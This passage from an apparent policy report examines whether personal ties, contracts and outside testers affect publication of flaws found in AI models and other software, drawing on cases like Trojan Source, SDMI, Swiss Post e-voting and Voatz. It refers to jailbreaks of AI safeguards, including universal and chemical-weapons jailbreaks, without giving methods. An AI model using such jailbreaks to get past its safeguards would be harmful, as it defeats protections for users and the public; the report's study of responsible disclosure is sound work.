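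Even a researcher with no personal ties to a developer depends on it for an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning during good-faith work. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects that use the same model.

### How the same tie can work both ways

Suppose Ana finds a jailbreak and has a friend on the developer's safeguards team. She messages him on Monday, he reproduces it that afternoon, and by Wednesday a filter blocks it. She no longer needs publicity to get the flaw fixed, and publishing would embarrass her friend. A stranger who sent the same report to a general address and heard nothing for two months would have more reason to go public. Users get a quicker fix because of the friendship, but the public may never learn that the safeguard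 failed.

The friend could also help her publish. He might tell her who approves outside publications and assure those people that she'll leave out the working prompts. *The platformization of cybersecurity uncovering articulation work in bug bounty platforms*, a study based on interviews with 13 bounty managers, lists attracting good hackers and negotiating disclosure schedules among the managers' tasks. A manager who wants a skilled hunter to come back has a reason to agree to the disclosure date she prefers. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would leave METR's conclusions about risk alone, and this may also have depended on a relationship that a newcomer wouldn't have.

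Whether personal ties to a developer make publication more or less likely probably depends on what the tester wants. Someone who only wants the flaw fixed can stop once a friend at the developer has fixed it. An organisation that makes its name by publishing reports is more likely to use its standing to get permission to publish.

### What testers say about contacts

The best-supported benefit of knowing someone at a developer is getting the report read. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, and they note that most researchers can't do this. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped researchers get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, though Longpre and colleagues suggest that a backlog of applications may partly explain this.

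Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI in October 2025 fits this account, because he sent it to the company's general safety address. But nobody knows whether a friend at xAI would have got him a better response. FAR.AI has contacts at several developers and still has unresolved disputes with them over severity.

This testimony comes from a small number of researchers, and the 2024 paper attributes its observations to informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Both groups also want better reporting channels, so they have a reason to stress the failures of the present ones. Still, their accounts agree and are plausible. They are reasonable evidence that contacts get a report noticed, but very weak evidence about whether the finding is later published.

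Someone who finds a flaw but has no contacts at the developer may not go public either. In a talk on reporting AI flaws, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre says that people who find one tend to stay silent, email a single company, or post on social media so that nobody else publishes it first.

Gleave is a partial counterexample to the premise, since his ties haven't stopped him from criticising a client or announcing that flaws exist. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for OpenAI before release, yet his essay criticises OpenAI by name for its NDAs. According to the biography beneath the essay, FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the leading developers. The essay doesn't explain how those jailbreaks work, but that could be due to the danger of the material or a contract as easily as to his ties.

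Researchers can be cautious about publishing even when they have no personal tie to the developer. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a post on the blog of the security-testing firm Pen Test Partners, the author refuses to accept platform terms that limit publication because such terms remove one of the few ways to put pressure on a company. But the firm would publish only after a long internal debate about the ethics. If it decided against publishing, an outsider might wrongly suspect a friendship or a hope of future business.

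### One flaw reported to many suppliers

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson reported the same flaw to many companies, which makes it easier to see how personal contacts affect reporting. They had found that, in most programming languages, invisible characters normally used to mix left-to-right and right-to-left text could make code look harmless to a human reader while the computer ran something else.

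*Trojan Source*, a paper on a security flaw, describes how the researchers told 19 suppliers about it, starting on 25 July, and set a 99-day embargo. Seven suppliers took reports through an outsourced platform, six through their own web portals and six by email. All 19 confirmed receipt, and nine eventually committed to a patch. Eleven had bounty programmes, and five of those paid.

Suppliers tended to close reports that didn't resemble a familiar kind of flaw. Boucher and Anderson got further by naming the products at risk, obtaining official vulnerability numbers and bringing in CERT/CC, which accepted the case on the day they reported it. None of these methods requires knowing anyone at the supplier, so they can partly make up for a lack of personal contacts there.

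Personal networks mattered more for open-source projects, many of which had no way to receive a secret report. Companies that sell versions of the Linux operating system could often reach the right programmers, many of whom worked for or closely with them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), the researchers' blog post about the episode, says that such companies often want to write patches under embargo, if the finder can reach the right people.

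*Talking Trojan* (2022), the full study of the disclosure, compares firms with non-profits, and firms that managed their own response with those that outsourced it. In their post, the researchers warn of a potentially dangerous conflict of incentives between company-sponsored bounties and systems that coordinate many vendors. The conflict probably arises partly because a finder seeking a bounty is asked to deal with one company in confidence but needs to tell several about a shared flaw.

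These comparisons cover suppliers' reporting channels, not personal ties, and a company that answers its own email may still not know the sender. Measuring the effect of personal ties would require recording which suppliers the finders had contacts at and comparing those suppliers with the rest. Even then, the case would show more about how ties affect patching than how they affect publication, because Boucher and Anderson had set a date for publishing their attacks before they knew how any supplier would respond.

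They also reported a related flaw to four suppliers of large language-processing systems. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, only Google had acted by the time the two researchers gave a talk about the flaw in 2022, though Microsoft later began work on a fix. The post suggests that the reasons may include the cost of rebuilding large models, a different culture among data scientists and a lack of press interest. An AI company that ignores a stranger's report might therefore have ignored the same report from anyone.

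Interviews with AI testers could reveal what they do with their findings, but the existing studies had other aims. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers. That range would suit a comparison of testers with different ties to developers, but the questions were about daily work, testing strategies and risk assessment. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners about how they build and use test data, and prepared by reading participants' published papers and datasets where these existed. A sample with many people who publish is poorly suited to studying testers who don't disclose their findings.

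### Who pays the auditor

The best experiment on financial ties comes from pollution control. It measured whether auditors reported accurately to a regulator, but didn't test whether people publish security flaws.

In Gujarat, India, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

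At those factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if they were more accurate. The other factories kept the usual system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors.

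The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors were apparently inventing results that showed factories just within the law. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

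Some audit firms worked under both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the reformed factories. It is therefore unlikely that the reform only attracted more honest auditors.

The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid. Factories on the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, below the estimated 40,000 it cost to audit a typical textile factory properly, while auditors under the reform received 45,000. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

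The experiment gives some reason to worry about funding and repeat contracts in AI testing. OpenAI says it pays assessors regardless of what they find, which removes one temptation, but it still chooses whom to hire next, as the factories did. The experiment has no bearing on the effects of friendship. The auditors' misconduct was also different, because they reported false numbers, while an AI tester who keeps a true finding private may be acting honestly and even wisely.

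### A former employee who is free to publish

Suppose Ana left her job at the developer a year ago. She holds no shares, wants no further work from it and has no remaining duty of confidentiality. Many former employees still have such a duty, because confidentiality terms often outlast the job. Ana finds a serious jailbreak while using an ordinary account.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a former employer's AI system will probably message a former colleague first. This is only weak evidence that personal ties affect reporting, because coordinated disclosure asks every finder to tell the developer first. It is harder to predict what she will do if the developer says it has fixed the flaw and she finds that it hasn't. Loyalty might keep her quiet, but she knows the system well enough to recognise a poor excuse, and journalists are more likely to believe her than a stranger. If she then publishes,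 her tie will have affected how and when she disclosed the flaw, but not whether she did.

A former OpenAI employee's contacts at the company may be less useful than they seem. After OpenAI's disputed firing of three employees, staff may hesitate to discuss a flaw with a former colleague.

A researcher could also report a flaw to a regulator. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a paper on whistleblowing, describes legal threats its authors received after reporting flaws to companies outside the technology industry. The authors now report flaws in payment systems to banking regulators instead of the banks, which protects the researcher and puts pressure on the whole industry to fix the problem. The public still doesn't learn of the flaw, but the company can no longer decide alone what happens to the report.

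Gleave worked briefly at Google DeepMind and now criticises Google's reporting channels in print, though criticising a policy is easier than publishing a flaw. Neither his example nor that of the imaginary Ana is conclusive, but his suggests that the premise is too broad. Personal ties probably make people more likely to report privately first, but there is much less support for the claim that ties keep them from taking the matter further after that.

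### Telling ties apart from caution

Cautious testers may be more likely to form ties with developers, because they get on well with companies and companies may prefer them. Longpre and colleagues worry that access programmes favour researchers who share the company's values. A survey could then find that testers with ties publish less, even if the ties have no effect.

In this invented example, 200 testers have each found one flaw, and none has signed an NDA. Cautious testers publish 20% of the time and bold ones 60%, whether or not they know anyone at the developer.

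| | Know someone there | Know nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious testers | 80, of whom 16 publish | 20, of whom 4 publish |
| Bold testers | 20, of whom 12 publish | 80, of whom 48 publish |
| Share who publish | 28% | 52% |

The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from who made friends with the developer.

Comparing how the same tester treats different companies would help isolate the effect of personal ties, much as researchers compared the work of audit firms in Gujarat under both systems. If a tester publishes most of her findings about companies where she knows nobody, but few about the one where she has friends, her general caution can't explain the difference. For the comparison to be fair, the findings would have to be similarly dangerous and the contracts similar. Researchers could also study what happens when a developer ends a funding scheme for everyone at once, because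 the tie then ends regardless of each tester's character.

If a developer has more applicants for research access than it can accept, it could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare how winners and losers handle flaws in products open to everyone, which would exclude flaws that the winners found only because of their access. This comparison would not isolate the effect of friendships, because a lottery can't assign them.

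All these comparisons require findings to be recorded before testers decide whether to publish them. Otherwise, the data will leave out testers who choose not to publish. An independent body could hold the records under seal, but testers would have to trust it with flaws they haven't published, and the most cautious might refuse to take part.

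## How unaffiliated testers change what becomes public

Suppose Ana has reported her screenplay jailbreak under an NDA and the developer has decided to keep it quiet. Someone who has signed nothing may find the same jailbreak and post it publicly. The developer may expect this and publish first, or let Ana publish, so that it doesn't seem to be hiding the flaw. That pressure can work even if no outsider ever finds the flaw, because it depends on what the developer expects.

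### The chance that somebody publishes

Let *n* be the number of unaffiliated testers who examine a product, *p* the chance that any one of them finds a particular flaw, and *q* the chance that someone who finds it publishes it. Each tester then has a chance *pq* of publishing the flaw and a chance 1 − *pq* of not doing so. If they all act independently, the chance that nobody publishes is (1 − *pq*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them does is

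1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

With the invented values *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.3, each tester has a 0.6% chance of publishing the flaw. The chance that at least one tester publishes it is about 11% with 20 testers and about 70% with 200. If *q* is zero, the chance is zero for any number of testers.

The same figures give a rough idea of the pressure to publish on a developer that already knows about the flaw. If it cares only about limiting embarrassment, it should publish first when a stranger's announcement would be at least about 1.4 times as embarrassing as its own with 200 testers, or about nine times with 20.

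An AI developer can fix a flaw without disclosing it. Once the developer fixes a chatbot that runs on its own servers, new testers can't find the flaw, and only people who found it earlier can reveal it. Outsiders may therefore put more pressure on developers to fix flaws than to publish them.

### What breaks the model

Testers don't act independently, and some of them can't publish. The table changes one assumption at a time in the example with 200 testers.

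| Change | Chance of publication |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The testers share ten tools, 20 people to a tool | 18% |
| Outsiders can't see half the flaws, and the rest are twice as easy to find | 46%, averaged over all flaws |
| Half the testers sign an NDA to enter a bounty | 45% |

When testers share methods, fewer flaws come to light. Everyone with the same tool finds a flaw or nobody does, so 200 people sharing ten tools amount to ten searches. However, shared methods also make a flaw that somebody has already found much harder to keep secret. If Ana found her flaw with one of those tools, the 20 outsiders who use it have found it too, and at least one of them will almost certainly publish.

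Access matters because some flaws appear only in internal records or unreleased models, where *p* is zero for every outsider. NDAs lower *n* by removing people from the pool of outside testers. If a big prize attracts the best testers, the loss is larger than the table shows, because those who remain outside will have a lower *p*.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody seems to have measured *p* directly, since that would require knowing how many people looked for a flaw and failed. Software researchers have instead measured how often someone finds a flaw that another person already knows about.

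In 2017 RAND, an American research organisation, studied a private collection of exploits, which are working attacks on flaws. The Intercept (2017) reported that other people found about 6% of the flaws in a typical year and 40% over the 14 years of data. If every flaw had a 6% chance of discovery each year, others would have found about 58% in 14 years. One explanation for the lower actual figure is that some flaws are easy to find and others almost impossible.

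Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND counted only rediscoveries that became public, so it missed spies and criminals who found the same flaws and told nobody. That is a serious problem for estimating the risk of attack, but it matters less here because this section concerns public discoveries. RAND's figure is closer to an estimate of the whole formula than of *p* alone.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a higher figure from the records of four software projects. They looked mainly at serious flaws and counted how many of them at least two different parties had reported.

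| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

These are corrected figures. The original version, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, gave a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year. The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) examined the data and found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Often the same fuzzer had hit the same bug again.

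In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) accepted that they had relied on misleading labels in Chrome's database. They also withdrew a claim about how many attacks might come from others finding flaws the US National Security Agency kept secret. For the revised paper, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those from two different parties.

The 10.8% still includes cases in which Google's own fuzzer and an outsider found the same Chrome flaw, because attackers can use similar tools. That makes sense for estimating attacks, but Google controls whether its fuzzer's findings are published, so the figure overstates how often two outsiders found the same flaw. On the other hand, the records usually stop at the patch and miss some duplicates. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited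 only one.

RAND's result probably differs from this one largely because of the data. RAND studied flaws from a private collection, while the public databases held flaws that somebody had found and chosen to report. Herr and colleagues also quote figures from Bugcrowd, where testers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. That fits the idea that less serious flaws are easier to find.

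All these figures predate the AI tools people now use to find bugs. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026) wrote that the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day. He said duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, described independent groups using language models and reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

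This is the shared-tool case from the table, and it can end an embargo early. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a Linux flaw that became public ahead of schedule after a second discovery. Another participant on the mailing list Lang was writing to argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. That is a fair warning to anyone planning a long embargo on a flaw that is easy to find, but it goes too far for one that only an expert with an unusual prompt could find.

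Linux's code is open to everyone, so thousands of people can run the same tool over it. Outsiders can all send prompts to a closed AI model, but they can't run a tool over its internals. There seem to be no comparable figures for jailbreaks. The many universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention suggest that outsiders will easily find some way past a safeguard, but with so many to find, they may well not find the one a bound tester reported.

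### When researchers publish

The best evidence on *q* is a survey of 414 security researchers from a project convened by the NTIA, a US government agency. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) reports that 92% usually reported flaws to the vendor or through a third party, 4% usually published without telling the vendor first, and 4% usually told nobody.

More than a quarter of respondents had published a flaw because a deadline passed without a response, and another 20% had seriously considered it. Respondents mostly wanted to be kept informed. While 95% expected the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, only 58% had received that notice. Among those who expected a timeline, only 18% wanted the vendor to meet it whatever the circumstances.

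So *q* depends partly on how the developer behaves. As a rough illustration, suppose 4% of finders publish when a developer answers them and 25% do when it ignores them. With 200 testers and *p* still at 0.02, the chance of publication rises from about 15% to about 63%. The survey doesn't strictly support either value, because it counted researchers who had ever published after a missed deadline, and some of them may have done so once in 50 reports. It also didn't measure how many coordinated reports ended in publication, so the true *q* could be much higher than 4% even for a developer that responds politely and on time.

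The organisers recruited respondents through the press, social media and their own contacts, and warned that this would over-represent people who already knew about disclosure. The survey is also ten years old and predates chatbots. It still suggests that most outsiders treat publication as a fallback, as Leitschuh did with Zoom, and that developers can make them less likely to publish by answering their emails.

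### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry project, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting digital music. It offered $10,000 for each one defeated, according to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*. Participants had to click through an agreement, and winners also had to sign an NDA to collect the money.

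Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, entered the competition with colleagues from Princeton and Rice University. They turned down the prize so they could publish their work. In late October they announced that they had removed SDMI's watermarks, the hidden signals that mark a recording as protected. SDMI replied that the team's method spoiled the sound.

The two sides also disagreed about how many of the six technologies had been broken. According to eWeek's *Sound Hack?*, SDMI's official result was that entrants had broken one, while Felten's group and others who hadn't followed the official rules said they had broken four. Computerworld reports that SDMI acknowledged two successful attacks and wouldn't say who had made them. Both accounts of the official result can be true if the two attacks were on the same technology. Either way, anyone relying on SDMI would have thought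 the technologies much stronger than the outsiders claimed.

Felten's group planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April it received a letter on the notepaper of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body. Oppenheim, who wrote the letter (*RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, 2001), was a senior lawyer at the RIAA and secretary of the SDMI Foundation. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, he argued that the click-through agreement didn't allow participants to disclose what they had learned, and that doing so could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts ways of getting round copy protection. A repost of the letter, *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack*, shows that he also wanted the paper withdrawn and the workshop's copies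 destroyed. He sent copies of the letter to the Navy laboratory involved in the workshop and to Princeton's lawyer.

On 26 April, Felten (2001) told the workshop that his group would not present the paper, and that the RIAA, the SDMI Foundation and the company Verance had threatened to sue. Somebody leaked the letter threatening the lawsuit, and at least one website posted it with the whole paper, so the threat did not keep the findings secret.

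The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, then asked a federal court to declare that the researchers could present their work at another conference that August. In *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*, EFF argued that the researchers could accept a public challenge without giving up the right to tell others what they had learned. The researchers later published the paper.

Refusing the NDA mattered because a prize-winner would have given up the right to publish. But Felten still wasn't free to publish, because everyone who entered had already clicked through an agreement backed by a copyright law. He also had advantages that most testers lack, including a university post and the support of a legal organisation. A student working alone who received the same letter might never have mentioned the flaw again.

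### What deters outsiders who test AI

In the NTIA survey, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw. Most of them reported flaws anyway, but AI researchers have other worries as well.

According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Researchers who broke the terms risked a ban or even a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. HAI's description is now partly out of date, since Anthropic invites jailbreaks of Fable 5.

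In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre complains that companies suspended researchers without proper justification or process. In the model, a ban after publication removes a tester who was willing to publish, and others who hear about it may keep quiet.

A safe harbour can reduce some of these risks. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges under the main computer-crime law over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, but in January 2026 HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to relax some of its terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else sues. The safe harbour covers only AI systems the company owns or controls.

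HackerOne's AI safe harbour is optional, while its safe harbour for ordinary software is on by default for new programmes. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. It lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say whether Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour.

These are useful promises, but the published terms don't mention a right to publish or say that a researcher will keep her account. They also protect only research that the tester discloses ethically to the organisation, so somebody who posts a jailbreak on social media without telling the developer may get no protection. Safe harbours will probably increase the number of people who look for flaws, and so *n*, more than they increase *q*.

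### Easier reporting

Some outsiders don't report flaws because they don't know whom to tell. Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors that recommends a standard report for AI flaws, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect researchers, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company affected. The centre would also set a date for publication and handle companies' requests for more time. It would resemble Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse but cover a wider range of problems.

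Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe a tool that puts part of this plan into practice. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, including OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme and Anthropic's HackerOne programme, but this doesn't always leave the decision to the tester. In Anthropic's programme, testers need written confirmation of the timing before they publish.

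FLARE-AI requires a reporter to fill in six fields and shows up to 30, depending on which are relevant. It turns the answers into one report that can go to several developers, coordinators and public databases. The reporter can also download the report and send it anywhere. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. The tool's developers released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

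FLARE-AI won't necessarily make more flaws public. Its listed functions don't include public disclosure, and its creators want people to report jailbreaks responsibly instead of posting them on social media. If they succeed, some findings that would have been posted on X will go to the AI developer first and perhaps no further. But other reports will come from people who would have told nobody, and a report that also goes to a public database may become public even if the AI developer does nothing. Counting how many FLARE-AI reports become public within a year would show which effect is larger.

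### Weak claims and dangerous ones

A developer might oppose more outsiders publishing, arguing that many of their claims are wrong and some of the true ones are dangerous.

Weak claims waste people's time. wtarreau recalls that the earlier rise in Linux reports was all "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated text. By March 2026 most of the reports were correct, but the list needed more maintainers to handle them. Torvalds still called the list almost unmanageable, now because of duplicate reports. Publishing reports could reduce duplicates, since people who can see that someone has already reported a flaw have no reason to report it again.

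AI flaws need more care because a model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next 50 times. Longpre and Appel recommend that a report include statistics on how often the harmful output appears. If Ana's trick works in 70 of 100 attempts, she should say so, and someone whose trick worked once should say that too. Developers can also make weak claims, and SDMI's official result shows why a second account of the same test is useful.

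The danger depends on what the outsider publishes. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found 495 that attackers were known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. It saw no sign that the surge in AI-assisted discovery had increased exploitation, according to The Next Web. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary software, but not about instructions for a biological weapon. The finding also covers only six months, and discovering a flaw isn't the same as publishing an attack.

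An outsider with findings that dangerous can leave out the method, as Barton-Cooper did with his chemical-weapons jailbreak. But readers then have to trust the outsider, and a developer can dismiss the claim, as Intel dismissed Ferguson's. A coordination centre could address this by repeating the test privately and confirming the result without releasing the prompt. It would need access to the model and permission to produce dangerous material, and might have to get both from the developer.

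## Three systems examined by both invited testers and outsiders

A disputed claim about a flaw is easier to judge when other people have tested the same system. Invited testers examined two online voting systems and one AI model, someone else reported a flaw in each, and people argued about the results in public. Comparing testers on one system also removes some of the product differences that make it hard to compare an audit with a competition. Some differences remain, because the testers didn't always have the same version or the same access.

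### Swiss Post's e-voting system

Swiss Post, the national postal service, provides software that lets citizens vote online. In 2019 it was preparing a new version. The argument for trusting this version depended on "complete verifiability", which means that if someone falsifies votes by tampering with one component, other components will reveal the fraud.

Federal law required Swiss Post to have the system certified and to disclose its source code before first use. An accredited body ran its own intrusion test as part of the certification, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, which does not name the body or describe its findings. Swiss Post released the code on 7 February and called it certified in a statement that IPC, a postal trade body, reposted as *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019). The certifiers had therefore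 either missed the flaws that outsiders soon found in the code or approved it despite them.

The federal government and the cantons also wanted a public test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March. The firm SCRT operated it for the Chancellery, according to the University of Fribourg's document archive *E-voting*. More than 3,000 people took part. They attacked a simulated federal vote and could also study the source code, as PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* describes.

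Swiss Post set and paid the rewards, and the federal government and cantons contributed 250,000 francs to the test. The rules excluded attacks on voters' devices, attempts to trick staff with fake messages, and floods of traffic meant to knock the servers offline. The Chancellery conceded that some of the excluded attacks posed a relevant risk, but thought there were better ways to control it.

Participants sent in 173 findings, but none of them broke into the voting system. The Chancellery, the cantons and Swiss Post confirmed 16 of the findings, all at the lowest severity level, "Best Practice".

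Meanwhile, three researchers, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, studied the code outside the programme. They found a critical flaw in the checks. Someone already inside the system could have used it to change votes without leaving any proof. After a private report, Swiss Post announced the flaw on 12 March, 33 days after releasing the code and about halfway through the public test. By 25 March, the day after the test ended, it was responding to a second vulnerability report.

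Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* says hackers reported the first flaw as part of the public test. Swiss Post said in its statement only that international experts found it in the source code and informed the company. The final results also cast doubt on Swissinfo's version, because the flaw was critical and all 16 findings were rated at the lowest level.

One of the flaws researchers found that spring also affected Swiss Post's older system, which was already in use, so it was unavailable for the vote on 19 May. The Swiss Federal Chancellery then commissioned an independent review of the older system and published the experts' three final reports, which are collected in *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. The Chancellery also announced that it would reassess how it certified and authorised such systems.

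From 2021 the Chancellery also commissioned and published reviews of the improved system. The first report came out in April 2022. In September 2022, Swiss Post said it had since improved the system and planned to offer it to cantons in 2023.

Swiss Post has continued to hold public tests and publish their results.

| Test | Participation | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
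| 2019 | More than 3,000 people | 173 | 16 | 9% |
| 2025 | 2,600 internet addresses | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| 2026 | 5,479 internet addresses | 85 | 6 | 7% |

The share of reports that counted as findings in 2025 depends on what Swiss Post means by a finding. Swiss Post's *Hacker test passed* says the company confirmed one, a practical tip with no bearing on security. *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test*, which is more technical, says Swiss Post accepted 16 of the 26 reports as "informative", which would make the share 62%. Swiss Post paid one bounty hunter €500 that year. In 2026 it paid about 38,000 francs in total and let 20 selected testers examine the system in more detail than everyone else (Swiss Post, 2026).

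Swiss Post also ran a private bounty on YesWeHack, the platform that has no procedure for testers to request publication. Even so, Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme* gives the acceptance rate (24%), the total paid (€49,450) and descriptions of cryptographic findings. Swiss Post also published the full report of one tester, Thomas Haines, who had found a way to recover codes that the system was supposed to keep secret. A company can therefore be open about a private bounty, whatever the platform's usual terms.

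The Swiss case partly supports the premise about contracts. The Chancellery commissioned reviews for the public's benefit and published them. But the law that made Swiss Post disclose its code was probably the most important rule. Without the code, outsiders would have had little chance of finding a flaw in the system's mathematics, however free they were to publish.

These cases offer little evidence about personal ties. Two of the experts who reviewed the older system for the Chancellery, Rolf Haenni and Reto Koenig, had written an article on e-voting that was listed as a Swiss Post article in February 2019. The connection is slight, and the government commissioned and published their review.

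This case better fits the premise about unaffiliated testers. Three people outside the programme found problems far more serious than the 16 confirmed problems reported by its more than 3,000 participants, and Swiss Post disclosed the first within weeks. But nothing suggests that participants found the same flaws and kept quiet. The three researchers probably did better because they had the skill to know where to look, more than because they were free to publish.

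### Voatz's mobile voting app

Voatz makes an app for voting by phone. West Virginia used it in the 2018 midterm elections, and pilots followed in Denver, Oregon and Utah. About 600 people had voted with it by early 2020, according to company figures reported in MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can change votes in an online election app* (2020), and thousands more were due to use it that year.

Voatz had already invited a team from the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to examine the company. The team made five recommendations, and by 11 February 2020 it was satisfied that Voatz had acted on them or was doing so, according to Biometric Update's *Voatz blockchain voting app security questioned in new study*. The department called the examination a "hunt engagement", which usually means searching a company's network for intruders, so a good result would be weak evidence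 that the app had no flaws.

Voatz also had a public bounty on HackerOne and said nearly 100 researchers had used it to test the latest version of its platform.

Researchers at MIT analysed the Android app without an invitation. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers identify security vulnerabilities in voting app* reports that they found weaknesses that could let an attacker alter, stop or expose a person's vote. CISA received a report of the flaws before they became public. The full study came out on 13 February 2020.

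Voatz accused the researchers of faulty analysis and bad faith. It said they had studied an app that was at least 27 versions out of date and had never been used in an election, and that they should have gone through its bounty programme. If they had, the programme's disclosure setting might have given Voatz a say in whether the study was published.

Trail of Bits was already auditing Voatz when the MIT study appeared. Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, a foundation that paid election costs for the app's pilots, had hired it in December 2019. According to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), this was to be the most complete security assessment of the platform so far. Unlike the MIT team, the auditors could see Voatz's central server and its other internal software. On 5 February they received an anonymised summary of the flaws reported to CISA. It listed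 six vulnerabilities, mostly in a September 2019 version of the Android app.

The audit confirmed the problems MIT had raised and found others. It rated a third of its findings high severity, according to Biometric Update's *Third-party Voatz security assessment says third of findings were ‘high severity’*. StateScoop reported that in one of the worst, Voatz had stored passwords that an attacker could have used to pose as the company and send out malicious software.

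According to the changelog in *Voatz Security Assessment* (Edwards, Smith and colleagues, 2020), Trail of Bits delivered the final report on 21 February, added a record of fixes on 2 March and further responses from Voatz on 11 March, and published the report on 13 March with its clients' agreement. Most of the 21 days between delivery and publication went on the additions. Because the changelog starts with the final report, readers can't tell from it whether the clients had asked for changes to earlier drafts.

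Later in March, HackerOne ended its relationship with Voatz. StateScoop reported that Voatz was the first organisation HackerOne had removed. HackerOne said it worked with organisations that act in good faith towards researchers and give them adequate access for testing. Voatz blamed a small group of researchers who believed it had reported one of them to the FBI, but Voatz denied making the report. It promised a new public bounty of its own, according to Biometric Update's *HackerOne divorces itself from Voatz following months of disputes with researchers*.

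The Voatz audit shows that ties to a company do not always prevent auditors from contradicting it. Trail of Bits was working for Voatz and for a foundation that promoted online voting. It still largely confirmed findings that Voatz had rejected, and said the MIT team had followed sound security practices, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne cuts ties with mobile voting firm Voatz*.

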